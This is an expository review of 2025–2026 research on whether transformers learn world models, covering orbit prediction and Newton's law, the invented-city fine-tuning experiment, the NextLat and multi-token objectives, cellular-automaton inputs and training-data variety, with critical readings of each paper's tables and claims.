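In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that choices in the original set-up kept the transformer from learning Newton's law. The first is the number format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, which runs from −50 to 50 times the distance between the earth and the sun, into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. A transformer starts training with a random list of numbers for every token, so bins 3,500 and 3,501, which are neighbours in space, start out as unrelated as bins 1 and 7,000. The transformer has to learn the order of the bins from the orbits.

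The model that Vafa and colleagues released had learned the order of the coordinate bins only roughly. Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in its token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input, along which the bins lie in the right order. The best direction reproduced the coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.86. When they passed a circular orbit through this map, it came out as four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle.

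To see what would help, they trained small transformers on simple waves in one dimension, with $V$ bins and $D$ training tokens. The error of the learned map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Reducing the number of bins helped more than any other change tested. Increasing the embedding size beyond about eight dimensions gave no further improvement.

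Liu and colleagues measured the poor map only in the input embeddings, and later layers can correct it. They call it a "deal breaker" because a network can't compute a force without the distance, but the released model predicts positions far too accurately to be relying on only four fuzzy clusters. In the rerun by Internò and colleagues, the force was hard to read linearly in the early layers and became readable in the later ones. The number format probably makes the law harder to learn and to detect, but a model could still learn it.

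An alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that when a network predicts many steps ahead, it uses its own predictions as input, so small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this drift because every prediction must come from a fixed set of positions. Adding random noise to the input positions during training taught the network to tolerate its own errors. With a well-chosen amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every training set size.

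### Ellipses from long contexts, forces from short ones

Even with this change, the transformer did not settle on Newton's method. What it learned depended on its context length, the number of past observations it could use. Liu and colleagues trained networks on orbits of 100 points around a star of fixed mass. They then tried to read the gravitational force from the activations, as well as properties of the ellipse, including its length, width and orientation.

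| Context length | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 observations | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 observations | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Some elementary mechanics shows why two observations favour the force. Let $\vec r_t$ be the planet's position at step $t$ and $M$ the star's mass. For short time steps $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\lVert \vec r_t \rVert^3}.$$

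The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term is the pull of the star. A network given only two positions almost has to compute that pull, because its input leaves out the rest of the orbit.

A longer record makes a second method available. Every ellipse with the star at one focus satisfies an equation of the form

$$\lVert \vec r \rVert + e_x x + e_y y = \ell,$$

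where $x$ and $y$ are the planet's coordinates and the three constants $e_x$, $e_y$ and $\ell$ describe the ellipse. Three exact points are enough to determine them, and a hundred noisy points allow the errors to average out. The network can then predict the next position by moving along the curve. Liu and colleagues found that networks with longer contexts also predicted more accurately over many steps. Training for prediction alone therefore gives a network no reason to prefer the force when it can fit the ellipse.

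The short context is presented as a general preference for laws that depend only on the recent past, but in this experiment it works partly because the star's mass is always the same. In the original data, the mass varied and was not given in the input. Two positions show how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly the star pulls on it, so they can't determine the next position when the mass is unknown. Predicting it requires at least three positions, and more are useful if the positions are rounded to bins. A model with a context of two therefore could not have done the original task well.

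The ellipse-fitting network also retains the state. Once the star's mass is fixed, the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel determine the planet's position and velocity, and vice versa. The two networks hold the same information in different coordinates. A function that is simple in one set of coordinates, such as the force, can be complicated in the other and hard to learn from a few examples. This may partly explain why the 2025 model did badly on functions of the Newtonian state, though Liu and colleagues did not repeat the inductive bias probe on their own networks.

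The two solutions should make different predictions for systems that break Kepler's assumptions, such as a planet with two stars, where the orbit isn't an ellipse but the law of gravitation still holds. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better on radically new cases, but they did not test this. Their evidence for both solutions comes from linear readouts, not from edits to the activations.

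### Adding invented cities to a learned map

Researchers can test whether a representation is reusable by giving the model new tasks, or by keeping the tasks and adding something new to the world. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities. Each city had a random number as its name, and the models saw no coordinates, only questions and answers of seven kinds: the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, the area of a triangle, the compass direction from one city to another, the perimeter of a polygon, whether a city lies inside a polygon, and whether two line segments cross.

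A network trained on all seven tasks answered them well, and its activations formed a recognisable map of the world. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, collectively called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the network on 100,000 examples of one task about them. The data also included some of the original questions to keep the network from forgetting them. If the network answered every task from one shared map, learning the new cities' locations from one task should let it answer the other six tasks about those cities.

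After fine-tuning on angles, the network's answers about Atlantis improved on every task, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could answer only distance questions. The distance examples contained enough information to locate Atlantis, because a new city's position can be worked out from its distances to three known cities that aren't on one line.

Adding a second task did not solve the problem. Park fine-tuned the network on all 21 pairs of tasks and expected each pair to do about as well as the better of its two tasks, but pairs that included distance often did worse. To find out where the network had placed the new cities, Park trained a linear probe on the coordinates of 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times larger when the fine-tuning had included distance. Park argues that fine-tuning on distances stores the new cities in parts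 of the activations that the other tasks don't use.

When Park included Atlantis in the original training, the probe located its cities as accurately as any others, so their position in the middle of an ocean was not the problem. A lack of capacity is also unlikely to be the cause, because a network with about four times as many parameters showed the same harm from distance.

It is unclear why distance behaves differently. Networks trained on distance alone developed internal maps unlike those of networks trained on other single tasks. More generally, when Park trained separate networks on two tasks, the more similar their maps were, the better fine-tuning on one task carried over to the other. Park stresses that this is only a correlation.

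The experiment separates having an accurate map from extending it through fine-tuning, two properties that the inductive bias probe measures together. Park's network had an accurate map and could use it for seven tasks, but whether fine-tuning extended that map depended on which task the examples came from. A network that fails after fine-tuning may therefore have represented the state well beforehand, and it might have done better with examples of a different task.

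## What training data, objective and architecture change

Next-token training rewards a network for its prediction at each step, whether or not its activations hold a usable record of the state. Researchers have tried to reduce the resulting failures by adding training objectives, giving the network more direct access to the relevant input, and broadening the training data. The added objectives help modestly on street maps, while the largest improvement comes from an architecture with part of the true rule built in.

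### Predicting the next internal state

Unlike an LSTM, a transformer can attend to every earlier token, so its last layer only has to support the next prediction. On the five-position line, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same next tokens. The last layer could have identical activations at all three and still predict perfectly, because the network can compute the new position from the whole walk after the next move.

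*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, by Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, adds an objective that rules this out. The method, NextLat, trains a small second network alongside the transformer. This network takes the transformer's last-layer activations $h_t$ after token $t$ and the next token, and predicts $h_{t+1}$. If positions 2, 3 and 4 share the same activations, the small network can't predict which activations will follow "right". The walker may then be at 3, 4 or 5, and the activations at 5 must differ because "right" is illegal there. Training to reduce this error pushes the transformer to separate position 4 from the other two. The move "left" separates position 2 in the same way.

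The full loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \lambda_h \mathcal{L}_h + \lambda_{\text{KL}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss. For the other two, the small network predicts up to $d$ steps ahead by taking its own output as input, along with the true tokens. If $\hat h_{t+i}$ is its prediction $i$ steps ahead and $p(\cdot \mid h)$ the next-token distribution that the output layer computes from $h$, then

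$$\mathcal{L}_h = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \text{SmoothL1}\big(h_{t+i}, \hat h_{t+i}\big)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid h_{t+i}) \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid \hat h_{t+i})\big)\Big].$$

SmoothL1 grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. $\mathcal{L}_h$ compares the predicted activations with the actual ones, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ compares the token predictions that each set produces. Both losses use the actual activations as fixed targets, because the transformer could otherwise lower the loss by making all its activations alike. After training, the transformer runs without the small network.

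### What the theorem guarantees

Teoh and colleagues call $h_t$ a belief state if it predicts the entire future as well as the full sequence does:

$$P(x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_T \mid h_t) = P(x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_T \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t).$$

They prove that $h_t$ is a belief state if both the next-token predictions and the small network's predictions are exact. The proof works backwards from the end of the sequence. By assumption, $h_{T-1}$ is enough to predict the last token. If $h_{k+1}$ is enough to predict everything after token $k+1$, then $h_k$ is enough to predict everything after token $k$, because the output layer gives the right probabilities for token $k+1$ from $h_k$, and the small network computes $h_{k+1}$ from $h_k$ and that token. Predicting one step ahead is therefore sufficient, and a larger $d$ only gives training more information to learn from. Next-token prediction alone does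 not guarantee a belief state, as the example of positions 2, 3 and 4 shows.

The theorem guarantees less compactness than the paper's title suggests. A belief state must contain enough information to predict the future, but it may contain more. Activations that encoded the entire list of moves would also qualify, so two routes to the same intersection need not produce the same activations. The small network's limited dimensions and capacity push it towards a compact summary, but the proof doesn't include either constraint.

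The assumption of exact next-token predictions is also strong. On random walks, a model with exact predictions already allows the right continuations after every legal sequence, with or without the added loss. NextLat's practical value therefore depends on how it affects models whose predictions are still inexact.

### Better routes, slightly better compression

Teoh and colleagues trained four transformers on the random taxi walks from 2024. Each had 48 layers and a 384-dimensional residual stream, and trained for six passes through the data. One used only next-token prediction. Another used multi-token prediction, with extra outputs that predict the following eight tokens. A third used joint multi-token prediction, which also predicts later tokens but gives the model the true tokens in between. All four always ranked a legal turn first on ordinary walks.

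| Objective | Valid routes | Compression | Valid routes with 75% random detours | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% | 160.1 |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% | 57.7 |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% | 215.8 |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% | 52.7 |

NextLat has the highest compression score, but only by 0.06, and it ties with multi-token prediction on detours. The published scores have no error estimates. All the detour scores are whole percentages, which would fit tests of 100 routes each. If so, their standard errors would be two to four points, and the ten-point gain over next-token prediction would probably be real.

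The last column estimates how many directions the activations spread over. NextLat and multi-token prediction both use about a third as many directions as next-token prediction. But multi-token prediction has no better compression score than next-token prediction, so using fewer directions does not by itself mean that a model treats two routes to the same state alike.

These results look much better than those from 2024, when the random-walk model scored 0.50 on compression and completed 74% of routes with the same rate of random detours. But Teoh and colleagues tested only pairs of intersections at most 50 moves apart, while the 2024 tests allowed up to 100. They reasoned that random walks teach a model little about reaching distant goals, so planning failures on more distant pairs would look like errors in the map. The easier pairs probably explain much of the apparent progress, since Beckmann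 and colleagues found almost identical compression scores for a narrow next-token model and the large 2024 one. The added objective may still help, because the narrow network trained with it made errors less than half as often as the one trained without it.

### The small network learns the step-by-step rule

NextLat doesn't require knowing the true process, because its targets are the transformer's own activations. It also helps on tasks other than the taxi map, such as the graphs with several arms, where next-token training fails to learn the first step. Transformers trained with NextLat found the right path in nearly every new graph, even with seven arms. For each type of graph, $d$ was set so that the goal lay within the range of the predictions, which required knowing the path length. Multi-token prediction had the same range and did worse, so the range alone doesn't explain the success.

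Another experiment used sequences of reorderings of five objects. Two-layer transformers trained on sequences of 12 reorderings failed on longer ones, with or without NextLat. Teoh and colleagues then started the small network from the transformer's activations after the first token and let it run by itself. It was more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36 reorderings. The small network, which researchers normally discard after training, had learned a rule it could apply step by step, while the transformer had not.

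NextLat has so far shown little benefit on ordinary language. Models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, averaged 58.82% accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests with next-token prediction, 58.79% with NextLat predicting one step ahead, and 59.21% with NextLat predicting two. Both NextLat versions were slightly worse at predicting the next token.

### Looking several tokens ahead can create shortcuts

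*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that multi-token prediction can encourage illegal moves, although it should also help a network merge different histories that lead to the same future. The paper's smallest example has two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. A simple linear model learns one matrix for the first step and another for the second. Once the second matrix links both C and D to E, training the model to predict E two steps after A strengthens the link from A to C, but also the link from A to D, a step that is in neither path.

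The effect also appears in small transformers that navigate random graphs of 100 nodes. Predicting four tokens instead of one lowered the total probability of legal moves from 0.995 to 0.985. The average probability of one illegal shortcut rose from 0.000027 to 0.000104.

Zhong and colleagues try to prevent this with latent semantic enhancement. Let $\hat h_{n,k}$ be the internal state from which the network predicts the token $k$ steps ahead. Their loss, averaged over positions $n$, is

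$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(x_{n+k} \mid \hat h_{n,k}) + \lambda_l \sum_{k=2}^{K} \lVert \hat h_{n,k} - h_{n+k-1} \rVert^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{k=2}^{K} \lVert \hat h_{n,k} - E(x_{n+k}) \rVert^2,$$

where $E(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$. The middle term pulls each prediction towards the activations that the network will have after reading the true tokens in between. The paper calls these activations the ground truth, but they come from the network itself, so the method does not use the true map either.

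Unlike NextLat, this loss does not hold the activations fixed as targets, and it needs its last term. Without that term, the average cosine similarity between activations for unrelated situations on an artificial street graph was about 0.68 instead of 0.09. The method also predicts future activations without seeing the intermediate moves. If several moves are equally likely, the squared error pushes the prediction towards an average of the possible futures. This matters little on shortest routes, where the destination largely fixes each turn, but could be a serious weakness on random walks.

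On the random graph, the enhancement undid part of the damage. With four-token prediction, the probability of legal moves recovered to 0.990, still below that of next-token training. Zhong and colleagues then trained on Manhattan's shortest routes:

| Objective | Valid routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 99.3% | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 69.2% |
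| Four tokens | 99.7% | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.195 | 70.8% |
| Eight tokens | 99.5% | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 71.6% |
| Four tokens, enhanced | 99.7% | 0.135 | 0.327 | 0.213 | 72.7% |
| Eight tokens, enhanced | 99.8% | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 73.3% |

From the first row of the table to the last, compression rises by 0.035, or about two standard errors. Distinction precision falls by 0.072, or more than three standard errors, so the clearest change in the table is for the worse. The objective was designed to make the activations after two routes to the same state more similar, and their average similarity rises from 0.69 to 0.85, but the continuations barely become more consistent.

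The detour scores aren't comparable with NextLat's, because NextLat trained its models on random walks and replaced 75% of turns in its tests. At a detour rate of 1%, about 68% of routes should contain no detour, so the next-token model recovered on roughly one in 25 of the routes with a detour, and the best enhanced model on about one in six.

### Cellular automata at four levels of difficulty

Guo and Liu obtained much larger gains by changing which parts of the input a network receives together. They used cellular automata on an 8-by-8 grid whose opposite edges join. A cell's next value depends on its own value, 0 or 1, and on how many of its eight neighbours are 1. A rule is therefore a table with 18 entries, and there are $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ possible rules. The network sees eight frames and has to produce the next eight, and an answer counts only if all 512 cells are right. There are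 four levels:

1. Every sequence follows one familiar rule, Conway's Game of Life.
2. The sequences are new, but their rules appeared in training.
3. The rules are new, and the eight frames show every entry that the network needs.
4. The rules are new, and the frames omit a needed entry. The network can infer it from another entry, because in these rules certain pairs always have opposite outcomes.

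At level 3, the network has to find an earlier cell in the same situation as the current one and copy what that cell became. The transformer reads the grid as a list of 64 tokens per frame, so a situation and its outcome are far apart in the input. Guo and Liu attached to each token its cell's three-by-three neighbourhood from the previous frame. The token then carries an outcome together with the situation that produced it. These are the percentages of complete continuations that were right, averaged over three runs:

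| Transformer | Parameters | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 3, separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 166,000 | 100 | 28.7 | 25.8 | 5.3 | 17.8, 28.6, 31.2 |
| 4 layers | 925,000 | 100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 78.6 | 92.6, 76.4, 87.8 |
| 6 layers | 2.9 million | 100 | 39.5 | 37.3 | 43.1 | 49.0, 4.1, 58.9 |
| 8 layers | 6.6 million | 100 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 0.2 | 4.1, 84.7, 69.2 |
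| 2 layers with neighbourhood | 167,000 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 73.2 | 99.8, 99.9, 99.9 |
| 4 layers with neighbourhood | 926,000 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 99.9, 100, 99.9 |

The scores at levels 2 and 3 are similar, which suggests that the networks infer rules from the frames instead of recalling them from training. The measure is also demanding, since a network that got 99.9% of cells right would complete only about 60% of continuations if errors were independent.

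The four-layer transformer did better than the larger ones, but this is weak evidence about size because scores varied widely between runs. One six-layer run and one eight-layer run got stuck at 4.1%, the score of a predictor that ignores the frames. Without them, the six-layer and eight-layer averages would be about 54% and 77%, still below the four-layer network's 85.6%. Longer training raised one six-layer run from 49.0% to 88.3%, but no stuck run recovered. An eight-layer run that had reached 84.7% got stuck when the researchers repeated it from the same random seed with a longer schedule. Size therefore seems to affect how reliably training finds a solution as well as how good the solution is.

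### An architecture that contains part of the answer

The neighbourhood input added only 704 parameters to the two-layer transformer, so extra capacity cannot explain the jump from 25.8% to 99.9%. Guo and Liu also built a network with 2,625 parameters whose attention pairs each situation with its outcome by design. It was perfect at the first three levels in every run but scored 42.2% at level 4, because the frames there contain no matching situation.

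The way a network encodes position also affects its accuracy. On the Game of Life, a two-layer transformer that encoded only distances along the list completed 39.1% of continuations, and 95% of its errors fell on cells at the border. A cell's left neighbour in the previous frame is normally 65 tokens back, but only 57 for a cell in the first column. Encoding rows and columns separately raised the score to 100%. This gain did not carry over to the two-layer network with the neighbourhood input, which scored 44.3% on unseen rules with separate row and column encodings, but 99.9% when it learned an encoding for each position.

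This remedy depends on knowing the true process. The designers knew that a cell depends on its immediate neighbours one step earlier, and they supplied that information. In Othello, a three-by-three window would miss much of what determines a flip, since the disc at the other end of an enclosed line can be seven squares away. The level 4 scores also depended on a change to the training data. The experimenters raised the share of sequences that omit a needed entry from about 0.02%, the natural rate, to 10%. Most of the evidence comes from the small grid, and exploratory tests on continuous physical systems gave mixed results for both kinds of change.

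### Broader experience in a pretrained model

More varied training data can help without a change to the network. In the taxi and Othello experiments, models trained on random-play data generalised better than those trained on purposeful data, and larger datasets made chess models harder to attack. These comparisons usually also changed the amount of training or the kind of play. *Internalized Experience* (Long, Dai and colleagues, 2026) separated variety from the length of training, though with a different kind of model.

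The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a pretrained language model with about half a billion parameters, fine-tuned rather than trained from scratch. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The model learned from questions about which action was valid, with answers that a simulator derived from the true rules, whereas a model trained only on legal sequences never sees an action marked as invalid. The results therefore concern how a pretrained model learns from a simulator's answers.

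Long and colleagues trained a model on trajectories from artificial worlds in which objects have properties and an action is valid only if certain conditions hold. They used 20 types of action and varied the number of distinct trajectories from 50 to 1,600. The number of training steps stayed the same, so the model saw each trajectory about 32 times as often with 50 as with 1,600. Accuracy at choosing a valid action in new cases rose from 39.0% with 50 trajectories to 61.8% with 1,600, and most of the gain came by 800. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose correctly for every tested order of the options.

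Although the larger set was 32 times the size of the smaller one, it had only about 24 times as many distinct combinations of state and action at the first step of a trajectory (1,191 versus 50) and about 8 times as many at the fourth (291 versus 35). Choosing trajectories for their coverage of later steps might help more than adding random ones, although the study didn't test this.

Greater variety improved more than validity. The share of cases in which the model predicted the complete next state also rose, from 20.8% to 46.3%. The model was still wrong in more than half of cases, so it had not gained a reliable grasp of the rules.

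Training on 20 action types instead of 5 reduced next-state accuracy from 98.7% to 47.7% on the same 200 questions, all about the original five types. Long and colleagues conclude that rules become harder to learn alongside more types of action. But total training stayed the same, so the model presumably got less training on each type, which could account for much of the drop.

The range of trajectory lengths in training also mattered. A model trained only on sequences of 16 actions predicted the final state correctly in 64.4% of tests across several lengths. Training on a mixture of 1, 4, 8 and 16 actions raised this to 99.0%, with the same number of examples and 30% fewer tokens. Nearly all the gain came from the shorter tests, since the difference at 16 actions was only 0.3 points. The mixture prevented the model from specialising in one length, but this comparison does not show whether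 the mixture would also work for sequences longer than any in training.

Broader training also helps outside the artificial worlds. With 1,600 training problems instead of 50, the small model identified the full set of valid actions more often in 12 of 13 standard planning puzzles. Its accuracy in predicting the output of computer programs, given the input and a record of which lines ran, rose from 18.0% to 37.0%. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters also chose valid actions more accurately after broader training in all 16 comparisons on planning puzzles.
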